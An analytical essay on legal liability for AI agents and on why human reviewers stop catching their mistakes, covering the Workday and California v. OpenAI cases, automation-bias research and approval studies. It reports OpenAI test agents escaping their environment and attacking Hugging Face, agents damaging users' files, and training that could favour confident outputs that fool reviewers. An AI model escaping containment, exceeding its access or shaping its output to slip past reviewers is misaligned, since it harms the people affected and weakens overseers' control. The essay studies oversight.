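A much larger American case concerns whether the supplier can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but did not sue the employers.

American anti-discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts on another's behalf. Mobley argues that Workday became employers' agent when they handed it part of their hiring. According to Chang, the main difficulty is that a legal agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, and employers cannot inspect how Workday's software scores people. Chang answers that employers keep enough control because they can reconfigure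 the software, overrule its results or end the contract. In Chang's view, they need not control every decision, just as a company need not control every judgment its lawyer makes.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let him pursue the claim that its software put some groups at a disadvantage, even if no one intended it. She reasoned that, if Mobley's account was right, the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In Chang's view, this would not make every software company liable, because a vendor takes part in the decision if its software ranks applications but only supplies a tool if its database just stores them.

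In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because it is based there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported.

Workday is now trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court on 10 November that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on the disputed features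 as from 112 that had. If that comparison is sound, it will be harder to show that the software caused the rejections. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Employers could still be liable even if Mobley won. Rejected applicants would be able to sue the vendor as well, and vendors would have a strong reason to test their rankings for bias, since one biased system can affect applicants at thousands of employers.

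### California v. OpenAI

The Moffatt and Mobley cases each involved a business that used AI to deal with the public. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and run the test, so it cannot blame a separate vendor or deployer.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored earlier warning signs, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

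The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total by itself doesn't prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack in July, because some of the incidents may have happened or come to light after it. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack matter more to that question.

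The state says OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the community shares. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return any money it obtained improperly, give up related profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. Hugging Face, which said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, isn't claiming damages in this case.

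In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. OpenAI said it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

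The last point could help OpenAI, which may have met the standard of its industry if other careful laboratories had the same trouble. It could also harm OpenAI, because it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if every laboratory knew of the danger. The court has not yet ruled on these questions. If OpenAI settles, as companies often do in such cases, the foreseeability of an agent's actions may remain undecided.

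### Proposals for better rules

All three cases apply law that predates AI agents. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to replace or add to that law, which differ mainly in who bears the losses that nobody can explain.

Strict liability would make a company pay for harm its agent causes, even if the company had been careful. *Acting with AI* traces the idea to David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that it might be the only stable rule for advanced AI. The customer would not need an expert to say what a reasonable firm does. If everyone took care and the backup failed anyway, the loss would fall on a company that profits from the agent and could spread the cost across its customers. The company would also have a reason to ask whether it needs the agent, since being careful would not protect it from liability.

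The best objection to strict liability is that it could discourage companies from using agents that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. A haulage company with 30 employees might keep a less reliable manual process because it could not afford one large claim. Blycha and colleagues similarly warn that strict liability could become an obstacle to using agents if companies have no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it.

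Legislators might limit strict liability to dangerous agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a law like Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species strictly liable for the harm it does. The paper acknowledges that liability would probably depend on foreseeability again, because an agent that had never misbehaved would not seem dangerous. Legislators might do better to list dangerous permissions instead of dangerous agents. A company would then be strictly liable for the results if it let an agent delete records permanently or move large sums, but not if it let an agent draft reports.

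Supporters of fault-based liability want careful companies to be better off than careless ones. Strict liability partly achieves this, since a firm that prevents accidents has fewer to pay for, but supporters object that the logistics firm would still pay the same for an accident whether or not it did its best. A better argument for fault-based liability is that a trial about fault can reveal what went wrong and help other firms avoid it. The main drawback is the cost. Legal and expert fees could easily use up much of a $100,000 claim, and someone who lost $2,000 would probably not sue at all.

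*Acting with AI* favors keeping fault-based liability and deciding who is liable by examining how the person and the agent shared the planning. This works best when a court can reconstruct what each of them did. The paper would let courts treat poor or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect, and shift the burden of proof to whoever was best placed to keep them, so that companies don't benefit from missing records. Both measures seem worth adopting under any of these liability systems.

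If every vendor had to insure its agents, the customer could collect the missing $30,000 from the insolvent vendor's insurer. Insurers might also refuse to cover an agent that can delete records without a backup, which could prevent more harm than a lawsuit years later. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making an agent's creator or operator fully liable at first, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits that would pay for damage. It warns that people who bear full liability will keep tight control over their agents, but tight control seems desirable for an agent that deletes customer records.

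But insurance does not settle who should be liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can influence only the risks that somebody would otherwise have to pay for. They also have few past losses on which to base their prices. Many claims could arrive at once, because most widely used agents depend on models from three companies, and one faulty update could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. Insurers would have to charge for that risk or exclude it, and excluding it would leave customers uninsured when they most needed cover.

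Another proposal is that whoever controls the layer that failed should pay for the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) compares the people behind an AI system to parents, who need not foresee a particular accident but should know whether their child needs glasses before cycling to school. A developer could be liable for careless training, a company for deploying an agent on a task it was unfit to do, and a supervisor for failing to step in.

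This rule sensibly assigns duties according to knowledge and control, and it gives each company a reason to fix its own part. But the customer would have to find out which layer failed before it knew whom to sue, and every defendant would have a reason to blame another layer. The two-year customer lost its records because of a mistake that happened between layers, so each company might be able to show that its own part had worked.

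The difficulty is smaller if only the companies have to deal with the layers. The customer could claim the full $80,000 from the logistics firm, which it knows and has a contract with. The firm could then recover from the vendor or the developer according to what each had done wrong, and insurance could cover either one if it couldn't pay. Legislators would also have to stop vendors from limiting their share to a year's fees, because otherwise the firm would still pay for most of the other companies' mistakes.

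## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The logistics firm's liability may depend on whether its employee was careless to approve deleting an account that the approval screen marked "active". People make this mistake so regularly with machines that are usually right that psychologists can produce it in a laboratory, even though it looks like simple carelessness. It has several causes, and a reviewer whose attention has drifted is in a different position from one who has worked out, perhaps correctly, that checking isn't worth the time.

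### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computerised aid. According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, 80 students each completed eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all.

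Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. It did not announce six events, and for the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
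|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The missed events are omission errors, and the students without an aid made almost none. The wrong instructions led to commission errors. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them, although the correct information was on the screen.

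The aid still improved the students' overall performance. An employer who counted only total mistakes would be right to keep it, but might not notice that people had stopped looking for the remaining ones.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Many of them followed it anyway, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these results very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds, though a correlation can't show that the feeling caused the errors.

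The percentages probably don't apply to offices. The students took part for course credit and were in no danger of crashing. The aid also failed on 12 events in 100, far more than most firms would accept. There is less evidence about modern workplaces. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and described research on AI-driven work as still limited.

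### Where attention goes

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two largely separate bodies of research. One was about complacency, in which people who supervise automatic equipment check it too rarely. The other was about automation bias in people who receive advice from a computer. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks at the same time, and it affects experts too.

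This easily explains omission errors. If the employee at the logistics firm also answers the phone, they have to respond when it rings, but nothing prompts them to check the database. Commission errors are harder to explain, because the person may be looking right at evidence that the machine is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people can look at information without taking it in. The employee may look at the word "active" without registering it because they are thinking about the caller.

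One of Skitka's results fits this account badly. Students with the aid did not steer significantly better than students without it, though they should have if the aid had let them move their attention from the gauges to the joystick. They may already have been steering as well as they could, or some of the attention they withdrew from the gauges may not have gone to any other task.

### Long watches and rare mistakes

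Even a reviewer with no other work would have trouble staying attentive. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants, cites Norman Mackworth's experiments on keeping watch and concludes that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings in a log. This takes more thought than clicking "approve", but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

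People are more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner.

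Suppose these rates applied to 1,000 proposed deletions. If the agent were wrong half the time, it would make 500 mistakes and the reviewer would miss 35. If it were wrong once in 100 times, it would make 10 mistakes and the reviewer would miss 3. The better agent is safer overall, although the reviewer is about four times as likely to miss any particular mistake. A firm that tested its reviewers during a trial period when the agent was often wrong would therefore be mistaken to assume they would catch the same share of mistakes once the agent had improved.

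### When a check isn't worth the reviewer's time

A reviewer may also have good reasons to stop checking. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the mistake, *L* the loss if the mistake goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, a check saves more than it costs if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an employee who earns $30 an hour takes four minutes to check a deletion, so *c* is $2. A check finds 80% of mistakes, and an ordinary wrong deletion costs $500 to fix.

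| Chance that the agent is wrong | Average saving from a $2 check | Saving for a reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.40 | $0.04 |

If the agent is wrong once in 100 times, a check saves $4 on average, which is more than the $2 it costs. If the agent improves to one mistake in 1,000, the same check saves only $0.40, so the firm would do better to skip it. The break-even point is one mistake in 200. Checking less as an agent improves can therefore be sensible, even without any psychological bias.

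An employee can have a reason to skip a check that would benefit the firm. Suppose a wrong deletion affects the employee only by reducing their bonus by a tenth of the firm's loss, while the check takes $2 worth of their effort or puts them behind on a target. If the agent is wrong once in 100 times, the check saves the employee only $0.40 on average. They break even only when the agent is wrong once in 20 times. At error rates between one in 200 and one in 20, the firm gains from a check that the employee has no selfish reason to make. Many people would check anyway because they are conscientious, but the firm would be relying on that.

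The same reasoning applies to companies. If a firm would pay only a tenth of what its customers lose, it has a reason to employ too few reviewers. A vendor whose contract limits its liability has less reason to spend money on an interface that makes checking quick. How carefully people check therefore depends partly on how the law and contracts divide the loss.

The firm shouldn't necessarily make the reviewer bear more of the loss, because that can lead to wasteful checking. An employee who feared dismissal as much as a $5,000 loss would check deletions even at one mistake in 1,000, spending $2 of time to save the firm $0.40 on average. A threat also doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognize mistakes. If the screen shows only database code that the employee can't read, a check might catch just 5% of mistakes (*d* = 5%). At one mistake in 100, each check would then save $0.25 on average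 for $2 of time, whoever bore the loss.

The size of the loss matters as much as the agent's reliability. For the customer whose lost records cost $100,000, a $2 check would save $80 on average even if the agent were wrong only once in 1,000 times. A reviewer who has sensibly stopped checking $500 deletions may also approve the $100,000 deletion without checking it if the two look the same on the screen.

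The calculation also requires the reviewer to know how often the agent is wrong. If an employee has checked 200 deletions thoroughly and found them all correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, three times the break-even rate. The employee would need to see about 600 correct deletions in a row to be reasonably confident that checking is no longer worth the effort. Few people would keep checking that long. Once they stop, they learn about mistakes only from complaints, which may come years later. By then the developer may have released a new version of the model, and people may still be skipping checks because of the old version's record.

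### Skills that fade

An attentive reviewer with every reason to check can still miss a mistake because they no longer know enough to recognise it. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains how this happens. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also take over when something goes wrong, which is usually when the work is hardest. But the operator has had little practice, because the machine does the routine work that people used to learn from.

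Bainbridge explains that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. People also learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. Operators need to know what the plant is currently doing, too. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time for this.

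She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. The logistics firm could have this problem within a few years. An employee who spent a decade tidying the customer database probably remembers that some customers order every two years, but a new employee who has only ever approved the agent's proposals has had no chance to learn this.

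Some of the most discussed evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software off.

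That is a large drop for experienced doctors in such a short time, which is one reason to treat it with caution. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could explain some of the difference. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

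Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, accept its result but prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, doctors practise that part less and focus more on others, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. This is a fair point about medicine in general, but it does little for patients whose doctor finds fewer adenomas with the tool switched off.

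In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less while the software was on. They suspect that doctors wait for its marks instead of searching. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but acquired a bad habit. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, which clinical trials should now test.

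A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the software and were no worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors may have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as the Polish study suggests. The trial was not randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

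The two studies do not settle whether a few months of using AI makes a doctor worse. They may also understate the risk of losing skill for people who supervise agents. The Polish doctors kept practising, because they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, whereas the employee at the logistics firm may never tidy the database by hand again.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

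Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs concentration, critical judgement, knowledge of the subject and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. These depend on practice or involvement, and the agent takes over the work that used to provide both, so people become less able to supervise an agent the longer they use it.

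Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor checking could change the agent. A tired reviewer tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim and to question a long one that mentions doubts. If the vendor counts approvals as successes and uses them to train the next version, training would favour confident summaries, even if nobody intended it, and the next reviewer would be even less inclined to look further. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on vendors training on approvals without checking whether they were deserved.

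The evidence for the main claim is uneven. It includes programmers' accounts of losing touch with the code they must review, and early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, which is not quite the same as supervising it. The two overlap with agents, because the person who gives an agent a task often approves its steps too. But many editors and auditors get better at checking other people's work over careers spent doing it. Supervision probably does the most damage when people approve things without investigating them.

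Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They answer that a search engine gives users a document to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is reasonable, but they concede too much to the idea that adapting would help. Employees can also adapt to the job by learning to approve every request within five seconds, without properly checking it.

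Better explanations and fuller logs may not give reviewers what they need, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that they would. Reading an explanation also takes attention, the explanation may be wrong, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer before forming their own view is more likely to agree with it.

### What agents add to an old problem

Skitka's students could check the aid at a glance, because their gauges were always right and were on the same screen. That glance would nearly always reveal any mistake the aid had made. An agent's reviewer usually has no such gauge. An employee deciding whether the firm should delete a customer's record has to look up old orders, and perhaps phone someone, and may still get it wrong. In terms of the formula, checks on agents tend to take more effort and have a lower chance of revealing a mistake.

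People stop checking partly because an agent may produce a plan, tool requests, messages to other agents and a long account of its reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues add that this material is spread over several components and can change or disappear before a reviewer gets to it. Reid and colleagues identify a risk that oversight of multi-agent systems becomes saturated before people have time to intervene.

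Fluent explanations are a newer problem. Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can give a well-written reason for every deletion, including the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. "This customer has been inactive for over a year and has no open orders" sounds more careful than "Delete record 4417?", but it gives the employee little more evidence that the deletion is right unless they look up the orders.

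The reviewer also usually hasn't followed the work. Bainbridge's operators could come in early to see what the plant was doing, but an approval request may arrive after an agent has taken fifty steps. Reviewers understandably take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts work most of the time, but they would not have protected the customer who pays every two years, because the plan to delete inactive customers looked sound.

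The difficulty varies with the kind of work. Reid and colleagues note that mistakes in software tend to surface quickly and that a program can often test for them, whereas a qualified person has to assess legal work. A firm could therefore see its programmers supervise agents fairly well and wrongly conclude that its lawyers will too.

The reviewer's own interests can also interfere with checking. An end user who asked an agent to finish a report by five o'clock has a reason to approve its requests quickly, because each one delays the report. A clerk who checks a colleague's work may have nothing to gain by approving it.

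### Trusting a good system too little

People can also reject good advice or waste time on unnecessary checks. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Mistrust may not have been the only reason. Bainbridge links the episode to the importance of skill, which gives operators status and the confidence that they could take over if necessary.

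People can also check too much. If the logistics firm's agents propose 960 deletions a day and are wrong once in 1,000 times, checking every one would cost $1,920 a day in staff time and prevent an average of $384 in ordinary losses. A reviewer who distrusts the agents may also reject correct deletions, so the firm keeps personal data about former customers that it no longer needs.

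## How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

The calculation for the deletion agent assumed that a check finds 80% of the agent's mistakes, an invented figure that was probably too high. In recent studies, researchers showed people dangerous commands, faulty code and wrong diagnoses, and counted how many they stopped. The share ranged from about 5% to more than 90%, depending on who was checking and what they were shown. These counts include people who approved without looking, so they measure how well people usually check, and a careful person might do much better.

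### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers that can ask permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

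Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocks commands that it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers below follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
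|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added almost nothing as a second check after it. They might have caught more if they had seen only those 116, without ordinary requests mixed in, but the experiment did not include that condition.

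Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but haste could also contribute, because a tester who approves everything quickly reaches the fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in the late group.

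Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also designed both the approval requests on which people did badly and the classifier that did well, and the planted commands were the kind the classifier is meant to block. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but that number doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

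The setting was artificial too. The testers were not working on their own code, and a sensible person might approve a destructive command when they have nothing to lose. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the danger was obvious, which it often isn't in real work. The true rate for programmers at work could be well above or below 13.6%, though it would have to be very much higher to reach 89%.

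Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Using real sessions avoids the problem of the test environment, but users chose their own settings, and those who approved by hand may have been doing different work.

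### What users do with real requests

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, which may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them and someone who never looked would approve 100%. Repeated approval isn't necessarily a sign of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that it can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving.

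The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, because the user can compare it with what they asked for. Many rejections are probably requests for changes unrelated to danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes either. But it does show that people who approve nearly every command will still object when they can judge what they are asked to approve.

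Many users let agents take some actions without asking. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request had not shown what the command would do (a few reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't report the times when it works.

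Experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it only about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

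This could be neglect or a better way of supervising. Anthropic favours the second explanation, that beginners approve each step while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible for programming, where someone who follows an agent's work and stops it when it misunderstands the task is probably using their attention better than someone who answers a hundred requests to run routine commands.

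The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they first seem. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data more cautiously, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and even they leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who disliked the agent also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025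 while the agent became more successful, so a falling rate can also be a good sign.

Settling the question would require counting the mistakes that each group let through. The answer would also depend on the work, since interrupting an agent does little good after an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API, which other companies use to build their products, are irreversible. People appeared to have some involvement in 87% of the API actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are likely harder to spot.

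### Programmers and hidden defects

In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was visible on the screen, but reviewers often have to find a fault in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the automatic tests to fail in two others, and made a mistake that the tests did not detect in the last two. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

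One task was to add up a member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds too. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge would have found nothing wrong. Testing it with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have exposed the mistake, because the code would have returned $50 instead of zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. One participant, who had failed a task without realising it, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The second figure therefore comes from people who had just learned that they miss defects, and the employee who approves deletions rarely gets such feedback.

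Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. In the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, the checking went as follows:

| What participants did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

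The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code, and learned nothing about the refunds. In five tasks, they had evidence of the defect on the screen but did not understand what it meant. If a firm logged only whether its reviewers had performed an extra check, the reviewers would look diligent in 65 of the 71 cases. Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, so they seem to have improved by choosing better checks.

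A firm also couldn't rely on asking reviewers how sure they are. Participants rated their confidence after 43 of the tasks in which they left a hidden defect unfixed, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

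A visible failure may make people alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and two more successes would have raised the rate to 27%. Participants also fixed 39% of hidden defects that came before the visible failure, well above the 9%, so fading alertness can't be the whole explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

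The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund mistake in 75% of attempts, but fixed another defect, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes, in only 8%.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the better-controlled studies come from medicine, though they test how doctors respond to advice, not how they approve an agent's actions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations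 with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3% and ranked it first in 76.1%. The flawed-advice averages understate the harm from errors because they include three cases without any. If the flawed advice had no effect on those three, the share of correct first choices fell by about 29 percentage points in the cases with errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of the physicians in each group did so. Some who avoided the errors may never have seen them, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice but not how often people catch it.

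Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with citations and let them change their minds. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

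One strength of this study is that the system made the errors itself. But the researchers did not assign the citations at random, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have been more likely to think a weak source supported it. The system also raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because it led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. Skitka's flight simulator study found the same pattern.

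Long experience makes people somewhat better at catching an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

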